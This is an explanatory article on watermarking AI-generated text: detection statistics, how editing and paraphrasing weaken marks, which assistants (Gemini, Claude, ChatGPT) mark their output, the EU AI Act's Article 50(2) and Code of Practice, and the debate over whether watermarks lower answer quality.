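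The length of that sentence probably has a lot to do with it. In a 30-layer tournament, ten tokens provide 300 zeros and ones, and about one unmarked text in 90 would average 0.5656 or more by chance. With 200 tokens, the same average would be ten standard deviations above the expected average for unmarked text, too far to be chance. A cutoff on the average score therefore has to depend on the length of the text, or short texts will cause too many false alarms.

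Some detectors have two thresholds. Google's published detector can return "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain", according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). This reduces both kinds of error but may leave many texts unclassified. In the forensic evaluation, the MarkLLM version recognised only 20% of its own marked texts, and 80% of its verdicts were "uncertain".

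*Watermarking* (2026) proposes calculating two p-values for every text when auditing providers under the European rules. One compares the text with unmarked examples and the other with marked ones, so the auditor can set separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the model and for wrongly clearing it. This addresses a gap in the usual test, where a low score shows only that the detector found no mark, and short marked texts often score low too.

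### What the published detection rates depend on

OpenAI reports detecting textGrain in about 80% of unedited psychology passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. The rates were lower for mathematics, but Rijo found no percentages for it in the text of the company's announcement.

Detection improves less from 200 to 400 tokens than the square-root rule suggests. A detection rate of 80% at this threshold corresponds to an average z of about 3.2. Doubling the length should raise the average z to about 4.5 and the detection rate to 98%. A likely reason for the shortfall is that some passages leave the model little choice from beginning to end, so they stay hard to detect at twice the length.

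Independent tests of SynthID-Text have to use Google's public code on open models, because outsiders can't switch the mark on and off in Gemini or Claude. Nemecek and colleagues ran it on two such models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. They generated marked and unmarked answers from the same random seed and set the threshold afresh at each length. Meta's team tested both SynthID-Text and textGrain while comparing them with its own TextSeal2. The results are far apart:

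| Tester | Mark | Model or text | False positive rate | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | textGrain | Psychology passages | 1% | about 80% | about 95% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 39% | 59% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 39% | 56% |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 89% | |
| Sander and colleagues | textGrain | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 89% | |

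Meta's figure for SynthID-Text is more than twice as high as the independent one at the same length, even though Meta's threshold was ten times stricter. The two tests used different models, and the mark is easier to detect when a model spreads its probabilities more widely. Meta also set the temperature to 1, which keeps all the variety in the model's probabilities, and tuned the competing marks to leave the answers equally varied. Nemecek and colleagues scored texts by the plain average rather than with the trained detector that Google also distributes, so they may have understated how well the method can work. It is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

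A stricter threshold greatly lowers the detection rate here too. *TTMark* (2026), which proposes marking pairs of tokens instead of single ones, used Llama-3.2-3B and allowed only one false positive in 100,000. At that threshold, SynthID-Text's detection rate was 50.3%, and marking pairs raised it to 73.2%.

Detection also depends on how a provider runs its model. When Sander and colleagues turned on speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts tokens, the detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50%. The rate for textGrain fell to 67%, or to 84% with OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding. Meta's setup used a separate key for the last token of each round, and engineers at Google or Anthropic may have found a better approach.

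The ranking of the methods deserves little trust. In Meta's tests, TextSeal2 came first or tied for first. In Mistral's tests, at 256 tokens and a 0.1% false positive rate, Mistral's own mark came first, with a detection rate of 91 to 95%. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat every method it was compared with, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures.

There is more agreement about code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen marked answer outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 50% would be guessing. The figures on the two models were 78% and 82% for prose, and 55% and 57% for code. Between 25 and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most of the code samples were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

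Other watermarks have the same problem. Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight methods on seven tasks with three levels of entropy in *EntroBench*, and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels. A single detection rate for a product is therefore not very informative unless the type of text is also specified.

### Editing, mixing and translation

When an editor replaces a word, the new word has no connection to the key, so its score is no better than chance. The replaced word was also part of the context for the next few tokens, so the detector computes different numbers for those tokens than the sampler used. According to *Watermarking*, SynthID-Text generally uses a context of four tokens, so one replacement can spoil up to five scores.

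OpenAI tested this on texts of 400 tokens, again with a target false positive rate of 1%. 樊 (Fan) reports that the detection rate was 92% before editing. It fell to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

A text can lose nearly all of its detectability with three quarters of its words intact, because each edit spoils more than one score. If the edits fall at random and each spoils three scores in all, 73% of the scores (0.9³) still fit the key after 10% of the words have changed, and 42% (0.75³) do after 25% have changed. The original detection rate corresponds to an average z of about 3.7. Changing 25% of the words reduces that to 1.6, well below the threshold of 2.3. This crude model predicts detection rates of 65% after 10% of the words have changed and 23% after 25%, not far from OpenAI's 66% and 17%. A longer text would be easier to detect after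 the same share of edits, since it starts with more evidence of the watermark.

Mixing marked text with unmarked text dilutes the signal. Suppose someone includes the 200-token text with 130 green tokens in a 2,000-token essay and writes the rest without a model. The whole essay would have about 1,030 green tokens, compared with an average of 1,000 for unmarked text of that length. Its z-score would be only 1.3, which one in eleven unmarked essays would reach.

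A detector can look for the marked passage by scoring the essay in pieces, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten pieces has a 1% false positive rate, nearly 10% of unmarked essays would have at least one piece flagged, so the threshold for each piece has to be stricter.

Dilution also means you can't tell from the score how much of a text came from the model. With the imaginary 65% watermark, a 200-token text that is entirely marked has the same expected z, 4.24, as an 800-token text that is half marked. Fan notes that OpenAI tells users its detector can't determine the proportions of human and machine writing.

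Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee have worked out the theoretical limits of detection in heavily edited text. They consider the case where, as a text's length n grows, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks as n^−a. The model's uncertainty, meaning the combined probability of all tokens except the most likely one, shrinks as n^−b. The excess in the total score is then roughly proportional to n × n^−a × n^−b, while random variation is proportional to √n. The excess grows faster than the random variation if a + b is below ½.

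For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, this is provably the best any test can do. The condition for Aaronson's rule is easier to meet, since it requires only that 2a + b be below 1. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.3, for example, Aaronson's mark remains detectable in a long enough text, but textGrain's doesn't. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these values would mean that 10% of the tokens were still marked and that the model's uncertainty was about 6%. The theorem applies as texts grow without limit, so it doesn't give a detection rate for any particular essay.

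Paraphrasing replaces many words and reorders others, which leaves few stretches where both a token and its context have survived. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, 58 of the 59 SynthID-Text outputs that the detector had recognised lost their mark after a paraphrase. Translation goes further, because it replaces practically every token. The translated words are unrelated to the original key, unless a marked model did the translating. (A later section covers how well detection works in different languages.)

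Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a mark survives light editing and mixing with human text, as long as enough marked tokens remain. They point out that how easily a mark can be removed depends on the length of the text and the detector's threshold, which people who call watermarks easy or impossible to remove rarely mention. Li Xiang, textGrain's first author, told Fan that for now the mark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste a model's answer without changing it.

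People can sometimes also imitate a mark, because in most schemes the key that detects it is the same one that applies it.

Li sees two ways to make detection more robust. One is to combine the watermark with other statistical signs of machine writing, though this would bring back some of the problems of style-based detectors. The other is to put the mark into the meaning or structure of a text, so that it survives rewording. *SemField* takes this second approach and reports average detection rates of 89 to 91% at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, in tests that included altered texts.

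Even a mark of this kind might be removable. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that someone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The result depends on those two abilities and doesn't show that removal is easy.

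## Which chat assistants mark their text, and what made them start?

By early December 2026, three of the largest providers had announced a statistical mark for their assistants' text. Google has marked text from Gemini since May 2024, when no law required it. Anthropic followed in August 2026 and OpenAI in October, soon after Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Both give the Act as their reason.

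### Google starts and OpenAI holds back

On 14 May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the watermark for text from the Gemini app and website. The company, which already marked AI-generated images and audio, said AI content should be identifiable because it can be used for misinformation and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It also said the mark wouldn't stop determined attackers. The announcement mentioned only the app and website, so it leaves open whether developers also get marked text when they use Gemini through Google's API, the interface that lets other software call the model.

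Google also promised to release its code, and later did, so its competitors could have used the same method. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* said at the time that it was unclear whether OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta would adopt it or develop their own.

In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had already built a text watermark but not released it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*, OpenAI was worried about hurting people who used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, including non-English speakers. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought a survey quoted by the newspaper explained the decision better. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. He argued that people determined to cheat could switch to an unmarked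 model, so OpenAI would lose customers without stopping the cheating.

Google had accepted that risk with Gemini, but Willison's argument explains fairly well why nobody followed for two years. A law that covers every provider in Europe removes much of the commercial worry, because a user who leaves ChatGPT over the mark will find that Claude and Gemini mark their text too. The law does less to prevent cheating, since anyone can still download an open model and run it without a mark.

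### Anthropic marks Claude everywhere

Anthropic disclosed its change by updating its help pages, which Barnes & Thornburg reads as a sign that the company was complying with a rule rather than launching a feature. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) covered the change on 12 August. Two days later, Anthropic published a longer explanation to answer questions it had received.

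Every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026 marks its text. This applies to the chat assistant, the programming tool Claude Code, the other Claude products, the API, and access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users cannot turn the mark off.

Anthropic's mark applies in every country, although the law that prompted it is European. Anthropic says that it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and will keep looking at alternatives. This is hard because a shop in Canada can use Claude, through an American cloud service, to write to customers in France, and neither the shop's address nor the server's location shows where the text will end up. But OpenAI has since limited its mark in ChatGPT to users in the EU, so a regional mark is possible at least for a chat assistant. Anthropic applies its mark to the model rather than to particular products,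 which probably makes it harder to leave some customers out.

The United Nations University pointed out in August that the mark explicitly did not cover older models yet. Anthropic began extending it to them in early November. On 10 November, the table on Anthropic's help page listed 18 models, and four of them still produced unmarked text: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. For a few others, the company was still finishing the rollout on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. By 3 December, a day after the legal deadline for older systems, the table had 19 models and listed text marks for all of them in Anthropic's own products.

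Anthropic's warning about non-default sampling settings applied only to Sonnet 4.6 in November. By December it covered six models, because the four newly marked ones and Opus 3 had the same weakness. A developer who uses one of these models can therefore weaken or lose the mark by changing a sampling setting, even though Anthropic offers no option to turn it off.

### OpenAI starts in Europe

OpenAI marked images and audio before text, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes those earlier steps. The company began attaching signed metadata to images in 2024, added Google's SynthID watermark to them in May 2026, and extended SynthID to audio at the end of July. In August it said on its help pages only that it aimed to do something similar for text. The text watermark it announced on 5 October used its own method, textGrain, rather than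 Google's.

Whether OpenAI marks text depends on the product and the user's location. According to Rijo, text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would start carrying the mark "over the coming weeks" for eligible users in the EU, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI didn't say what makes a user or an answer eligible. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default, and the company says that starting in one region lets it learn. API customers in any country could switch the mark on from the day of the announcement for some models, which OpenAI doesn't name in its documents. OpenAI is also working with cloud companies that resell its models.

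It is unclear whether the rollout in ChatGPT has finished. A Japanese company wrote on its blog that it had checked again on 6 November and could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users (Timewell, 2026). A month later, there still seems to be no public confirmation. Users can't check for themselves because the mark is invisible and OpenAI gives the detector only to approved applicants.

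The two companies also set different defaults for developers. An app built on a current Claude model produces marked text automatically, while an app built on OpenAI's models does so only if the developer turns the mark on. Under the Act, a firm that sells a chatbot in the EU under its own name is normally the provider of that chatbot, even if it uses someone else's model, so the firm has to make sure that the text is marked. OpenAI says its opt-in lets customers decide how the mark fits their obligations. Anthropic also tells developers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products. But a small company that builds on OpenAI's API and never hears about the setting could break the law without knowing it.

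### What about Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese assistants?

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in August that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to the EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content. Signing commits a company to marking text, but it doesn't show that the company has begun. OpenAI, for example, had no text mark at the time.

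Whether Meta's assistant or Microsoft's Copilot marks its text today is unconfirmed. Meta has at least developed a method, TextSeal, described above. Microsoft's case is complicated because some of its services offer other companies' models. For example, Claude's text carries Anthropic's mark when a customer gets it through Microsoft Foundry.

Mistral published its own method on 2 December, the deadline for older systems. The date suggests that Mistral had the law in mind, but publishing a method doesn't show that the company's assistant uses it. It is just as unclear whether xAI's Grok and Chinese assistants such as DeepSeek mark their text. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so being based outside Europe doesn't exempt them. Declining to sign the Code doesn't exempt them either, since the duty comes from the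 Act.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. A provider that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99.

The technical solution has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. In judging feasibility, the provider may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the law firm PLMJ, a solution is effective under the Code of Practice if people can get detection results and understand them, and there is no numerical standard for this. It is reliable if it correctly identifies content that AI has generated or manipulated.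 The other two terms have fairly settled meanings in engineering. A robust mark survives ordinary handling, such as copying and light editing, and interoperable tools work with those of other companies.

Detectors often miss short or edited texts, so no current text watermark would do well if judged by these words alone. Such a mark can comply because the requirement applies only "as far as technically feasible". That qualification also means the standard can rise. If someone develops a mark that survives paraphrasing at a reasonable cost, a provider will find it harder to defend one that doesn't.

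Article 50(2) doesn't mention watermarks. The Act's preamble (recital 133) lists them as one possible technique, along with metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints. A provider could in principle keep a copy of everything its assistant writes and compare suspect texts with the archive. This would work even at a temperature of zero, but the provider would have to keep its users' conversations, or a compressed form of them, for years. So the law is only partly responsible for companies putting a pattern into their users' text. It requires that machines can identify AI text, and the Code calls for a watermark to meet that requirement.

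The duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs an assistive function for standard editing, such as correcting the commas in someone's letter, or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. There is also an exception for law enforcement.

The exception depends on what the system is doing, so the rule can apply to one of an assistant's answers and not to the next. Anthropic doesn't sort its answers this way. It marks whatever words Claude chooses, including corrections. The Act allows this because the exception removes the duty to mark but doesn't forbid marking. A proofread letter still carries little of the mark, for the reasons given earlier.

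Translation is harder to classify. A good translation keeps the meaning of the original, which suggests the exception applies, but it replaces every word, which looks like a substantial alteration of the input. Anthropic marks translations in full.

Article 50(2) also has no exception for text that a person has checked. Article 50(4) does, but it covers those who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Mondaq, a website that collects law firms' articles, these publishers don't have to disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that carefully edits an AI draft may therefore publish it without a label, even though the draft still has an invisible mark when it reaches the newsroom.

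### The dates

The rules arrived in stages, and two of the later dates are easy to mix up.

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **10 June 2026:** The European Commission publishes the final Code of Practice.
- **20 July 2026:** The Commission adopts its guidelines on Article 50.
- **27 July 2026:** An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force and gives older systems more time.
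- **2 August 2026:** Article 50(2) starts to apply.
- **2 December 2026:** The extra time for systems already on the market runs out.
- **2 February 2027:** Signatories of the Code must have made their watermark detectors interoperable.

The transition for older systems therefore ended on 2 December 2026. The February date applies only to detectors, and only to companies that have signed the Code. The extension came six days before the duty it postponed was due to start. Companies had less than two weeks between the adoption of the guidelines and the start of the duty. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) noted in late June that the guidelines were still a draft. The short notice may be one reason Anthropic started with new models and OpenAI announced nothing definite about text until October.

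### What the Code of Practice asks for text

The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation involving more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. Signing makes enforcement more predictable for companies, because the authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at about 190.

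Most kinds of content need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all four tests. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one layer, because it can't carry metadata. That layer is a watermark, which the Code requires only for free-form text of more than 200 tokens.

A text of 200 tokens is only a short paragraph. As the example of the imaginary watermark showed, a detector that allows very few false alarms will usually miss the watermark in a text just above the 200-token limit.

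Providers don't have to use the exemption. Anthropic says that its supported models mark all the text they generate. An answer's length isn't known when its first word is sampled, so a provider that wanted to leave short answers unmarked would have to guess the length or start marking partway through.

The Code also has a separate measure on the non-removal of marks (European Commission, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* explains that providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove the watermark. It is usually clear when someone has stripped a mark from a photograph, but ordinary revision can remove one from text. Someone who reworks a draft until few of the original phrases are left will destroy the pattern without meaning to, and the detector can't distinguish that from deliberate removal. The ban is therefore more useful against services that advertise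 watermark removal than against individual writers.

Some of the requirements became milder during drafting. The first draft, from December 2025, required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", and the final Code makes both optional. Freshfields adds that the rules on marking within the model are softer. This change matters most for companies that publish models for others to download, since whoever runs such a model controls the sampler and can leave the watermark out.

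### The guidelines and the Commission's study

The Code describes how companies should mark content. The Commission's guidelines, document C(2026) 5054, interpret Article 50. They cover which companies and content it applies to, how the exceptions work, and how a company that hasn't signed the Code can show that it complies. The guidelines aren't binding law, so courts can interpret the article differently.

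Cobalt, a law firm in the Baltic states, reports that content already in circulation before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. Software can easily add a watermark or metadata to an existing image. But a model would have to rewrite an old article to give it a statistical mark, so in practice the recommendation can hardly apply to text.

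Puccetti's May 2026 study of text marking, written for the Commission, provides the technical background. The weaknesses it found in metadata and style-based detectors, described earlier, help explain why the Code's drafters chose watermarks.

The study also discusses how many false alarms a detector may raise, which the Code seems to leave open. PLMJ's remark about the missing numerical standard suggests that providers will mostly set the threshold themselves. One company could choose the researchers' usual false alarm rate of 1% and another Puccetti's one in a million. Both could follow the Code, even though the first would wrongly flag thousands of times as many texts.

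### Who can check a text

Under the Code, each provider must offer a way to detect its marks, in principle free of charge. According to Freshfields, however, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society organisations and "trusted flaggers" (organisations that EU authorities have recognised as reliable at reporting illegal content) always get free access without volume limits.

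Text is treated differently, however. PLMJ explains that the Code limits less reliable detection methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. The restriction protects people from careless accusations, but it also stops writers from checking their own text before handing it in.

Both companies follow this approach. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Some businesses that have to check marks on their own output can use it too. Anthropic added schools and universities to the groups that Freshfields lists. OpenAI decides on applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark, and nothing about the user or the conversation. Rijo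 writes that OpenAI kept it off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

The public can check files more easily than text. Anyone can check an image or a sound recording with OpenAI's public tool, and Anthropic has a free checker for the signed metadata in files made with Claude. In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a detection portal that covers text as well as images, audio and video. It opened the portal to early testers and started a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

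At present, someone who wants to know whether any of the large assistants wrote a text has to apply to each provider and run each detector in turn. The interoperability rule is meant to end this by February 2027. Freshfields lists four ways for a provider to comply:

1. Offer a standard interface that passes each query on to the right detector.
2. Put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.
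3. Join other signatories in running one shared detector.
4. Find another solution that works about as well.

The signpost suits images better than text, because anyone who can read a statistical signpost in a text can also see which words carry it and edit them until it disappears. A standard interface or a shared detector seems more realistic, and either would have to restrict access as today's detectors do.

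Checking a text for many marks at once also raises the chance of a false alarm, as scoring an essay in pieces does. To offset this, a shared service that tested each text against ten providers' keys would need a stricter threshold for each key. The Code's goal of a single check for all assistants therefore makes each provider's mark a little harder to detect, unless the user already suspects a particular assistant and checks only for its mark.

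### California and China

California and China also have laws on marking AI content, but neither requires a statistical pattern in chat text. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool that detects it. Neither duty covers text. The legislature later moved the law's start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(2). China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, do cover text, but rely mainly on visible notices. A chat or writing service must show a notice at the start or end of the text, at a suitable point within it, or next to it on the screen. Providers must also put a hidden label in the metadata of files, and the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. If a user asks for text without the visible notice, the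 provider may supply it as long as its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. The first reader learns more from a visible notice than from the European mark, but the notice is lost if someone copies the text without it.

### The terms side by side

The entries for Google in this table are based on its 2024 and 2025 announcements, and the others on what Anthropic and OpenAI had published by early December 2026.

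| Product | Method | Where it applies | Can it be switched off? | Who can use the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and website | SynthID-Text | No regional limit announced | Applied automatically | Early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers |
| Claude, including the API and cloud services | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide | No, but six older models may lose the mark at non-default sampling settings | Eligible organisations, including regulators, media, researchers and educational bodies, and some businesses |
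| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | Eligible users in the EU; completion of the rollout unconfirmed | Applied by default in the EU, off by default elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI API | textGrain | Worldwide, for some models | Off unless the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

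## Does the mark make the answers worse?

Anthropic says its watermark does not affect the quality of Claude's answers. A day after the company published its explanation in August 2026, the technology writer John Gruber attacked that claim in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" mean roughly the same thing, but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a model to choose the best word at every point, within limits of time and cost.

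Gruber concludes that a watermark has to make text worse, because it will sometimes raise the chance of a worse word and lower the chance of the model's best one. For him, the only question is how much worse. Anthropic had written that it usually doesn't matter much to the reader whether the weather is "grey" or "overcast", and Gruber saw that remark as central to the problem. According to 404 Media, the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis has also pointed out that synonyms are not always interchangeable.

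Daniel Jalkut, a friend of Gruber's, replied in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*. He says a model has several candidate tokens at each step, not "one true token", and the software picks among them at random with or without a watermark. The most probable token is only the one most in line with the model's weights and the text so far, and a human reader might prefer a less probable one. He concludes that changing which candidate is picked is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. He compares watermarking to reversing the digits of every number from a random number generator, which changes the numbers but leaves them just as random.

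In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber agreed that models pick tokens at random and that always taking the top-ranked one produces poor text. But he argued that developers use that randomness to improve the text, while a watermark's randomness has an entirely different purpose and so must make the text at least slightly worse. He hoped Jalkut was right but thought it "highly unlikely", and said the companies would show examples if it were true.

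He also used Anthropic's remarks about code against it. The company says that code carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact. Gruber thinks good prose has to be exact too, and that the main difference is that people can make sense of a sloppy sentence while a computer can't run a sloppy program. (He would object to a secret mark even if it did no harm to quality, which is a matter for a later section.)

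### Do the shifts cancel?

Gruber is right that the mark shifts individual word choices. In the one-layer tournament described earlier, a key that favours only "cloudy" after "today was cold and" raises its chance from 20% to 36% and lowers that of "overcast" from 50% to 40%. A reader who thinks "overcast" is the right word there is slightly worse off.

The shift may go the other way with another key, or with the same key after a different phrase. Under a non-distortionary scheme, these shifts cancel exactly on average, as the tournament formula showed. Gruber counts the times the mark favours a worse word but leaves out the times it favours a better one.

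The result also holds for complete answers, and for any standard of quality. Let Q(y) be the rating out of ten that some reader would give to answer y. If the mark is non-distortionary for a whole response, then

E over keys k of Σ_y P(y | x, k) Q(y) = Σ_y p(y | x) Q(y)

The left side is the average rating with the mark, and the right side is the average rating without it. They are equal because averaging P(y | x, k) over the keys gives p(y | x), which is the definition of the property. Q could be Gruber's own taste, with a 10 for "overcast" and a 0 for "grey", so the equation doesn't assume that synonyms are interchangeable. It also covers how often terrible answers occur, since Q could be 1 for a terrible answer and 0 for any other.

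The purpose of the randomness does not affect the quality of the answers. This kind of mark does not change the temperature setting. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that ordinary assistants almost certainly use pseudorandom numbers already, because they are faster and more convenient than truly random ones. Aaronson replied to Gruber that there is no original document for the watermark to spoil, because there is only "a cloud of probabilities" before the software picks an answer.

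The comparison with code doesn't support the argument either. If a model is confident that one word is right, a non-distortionary mark can hardly change the choice, in prose or in code. If the model is unsure, its choice often varies even without the mark. Gruber's demand for the best word at every point is therefore an objection to sampling, which he accepts because the alternative reads worse. Testing whether the mark makes answers worse takes a large number of comparisons, because two unmarked answers to the same question also differ.

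Jalkut's version is also weak where he writes that all the candidates are acceptable to the model, because some may be plainly wrong, like a date that is off by a year. His conclusion still holds for non-distortionary marks, which keep the odds of each word the same on average whether or not the words are equally good, but not for green lists, which make unlikely words more common on average.

This probably explains much of the disagreement. Gruber describes watermarking in terms of green and red lists, which another commenter on Aaronson's blog traced to an interactive essay Gruber had recommended. Gruber's argument is a good one against a green list, and the same commenter quotes research which found that such marks can have unintended effects on a model's performance. Google added to the confusion by writing publicly that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", which sounds just like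 a green list to anyone who doesn't know about the averaging.

Tests on real answers are still useful because the calculation has some limits. It averages over all possible keys, while a provider may use the same key for a long time. This hardly matters within a long answer, because nearly every phrase produces a new set of keyed numbers and their effects even out. It could matter at a point that comes up in thousands of answers, such as a common opening. The calculation also covers only one answer at a time, and it applies to the published method with two candidates per match and masking of repeated contexts, which Anthropic's version might not follow.

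### What users and raters noticed

Google did the largest test before it marked Gemini's text for everyone. It gave part of its traffic to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users had left. The *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text, in a passage that Daring Fireball quotes, reports that the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Both differences slightly favoured the marked model, and both were small enough to be chance. (The paper counts each rate as a share of all the thumbs, so one should rise by exactly as much as the other falls. The figures may be relative changes, which would fit if users gave more thumbs up than down.)

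The trial's strength is that it used real requests of every kind. The smallest effect it could detect depends on how many of its 20 million responses users rated. If they rated one response in a hundred, two thirds of the ratings were thumbs up, and half the responses carried the mark, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points. A watermark that turned two or three ratings in a thousand from thumbs up to thumbs down would then probably go unnoticed.

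Gruber objects that thumbs ratings are the wrong way to measure a loss of quality. He would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that listed mango and airplanes as its favourite tropical fruits, but not to one that wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That is a fair point, since a rating shows whether someone was satisfied with the whole answer. It can miss a slight loss of precision, and it can't show whether the answers a person gets became more repetitive over a month. He also suggests that a small loss is harder to notice in Gemini, whose prose he considers second-rate. If he is right, the trial is weaker evidence about Claude, but this isn't evidence that the mark causes a loss.

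Google also had people compare marked and unmarked answers side by side, and according to Anthropic's summary, the raters saw no difference in quality. Seeing both texts together should make small differences easier to notice. But any two sampled answers to a question also differ in content and organisation. Raters will mostly react to those differences, and a slightly worse adjective may not affect their verdict.

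The companies claim more than their published data support. Anthropic says internal testing showed no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the tests were or what kinds of writing they covered. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its mark did not affect quality, accuracy, creativity or speed, and its case is stronger because it published the Gemini trial. The notice that OpenAI added to its provenance page in October mentions only the expansion to text in the EU and the legal reason for it, and the OpenAI test results described above are about detection. The case that textGrain preserves quality therefore depends mainly on the same kind of mathematical argument as the tournament's.

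Goedecke, in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, describes a more informal test of whether readers could tell marked text apart at all. He built an online quiz with an open model, Qwen3-30B. Each of the ten questions showed three answers to the same prompt, one of them marked with SynthID-Text. Someone who guessed every time would score 3.33 on average.

The first 278 people averaged 3.92, but this may not mean they could spot the marked answers, because the marked answer was the first option in six of the ten questions. Anyone who always picked the first option scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, the next 73 people averaged 3.4, and the average was later 3.44 with about 4,700 responses.

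With that many people, 3.44 is too far above 3.33 to be luck. Goedecke suspects that some people still chose the first option every time, which now gave a score of 4. About one person in six would have to do this to produce the whole excess. In the first version, 51 people scored exactly 6, about 35 more than guessing would produce. Those extra 35 were roughly one participant in eight, so his explanation is plausible, though it may not account for all of the difference. He says the test wasn't a scientific study and that anyone could have faked the results. Still, the test makes it unlikely that the mark fills answers with odd words, because a few thousand readers would have spotted them.

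### Meta's blind comparison

The most detailed human test of a watermark in this family is Meta's evaluation of the first TextSeal. Sander and colleagues produced marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The English questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Three people judged each pair without knowing which answer had the mark. All had native-level fluency, postgraduate education and at least two years of experience. They could prefer either answer or call both equally good or equally bad.

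A majority of the three judges preferred the marked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked one in 620. The other 4,737 cases, or 79%, were ties, including those where the judges split. English was the only language in which the unmarked answers were preferred more often, by 146 to 124, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

A small test can miss a real difference, so the Meta team also checked whether their data could rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit, which they set at 5 percentage points. This is called an equivalence test. The plausible differences ranged from 0.6 points in favour of the unmarked answers to 1.4 in favour of the marked ones, well inside the limit. Each language also passed when tested separately, except Arabic, which narrowly missed.

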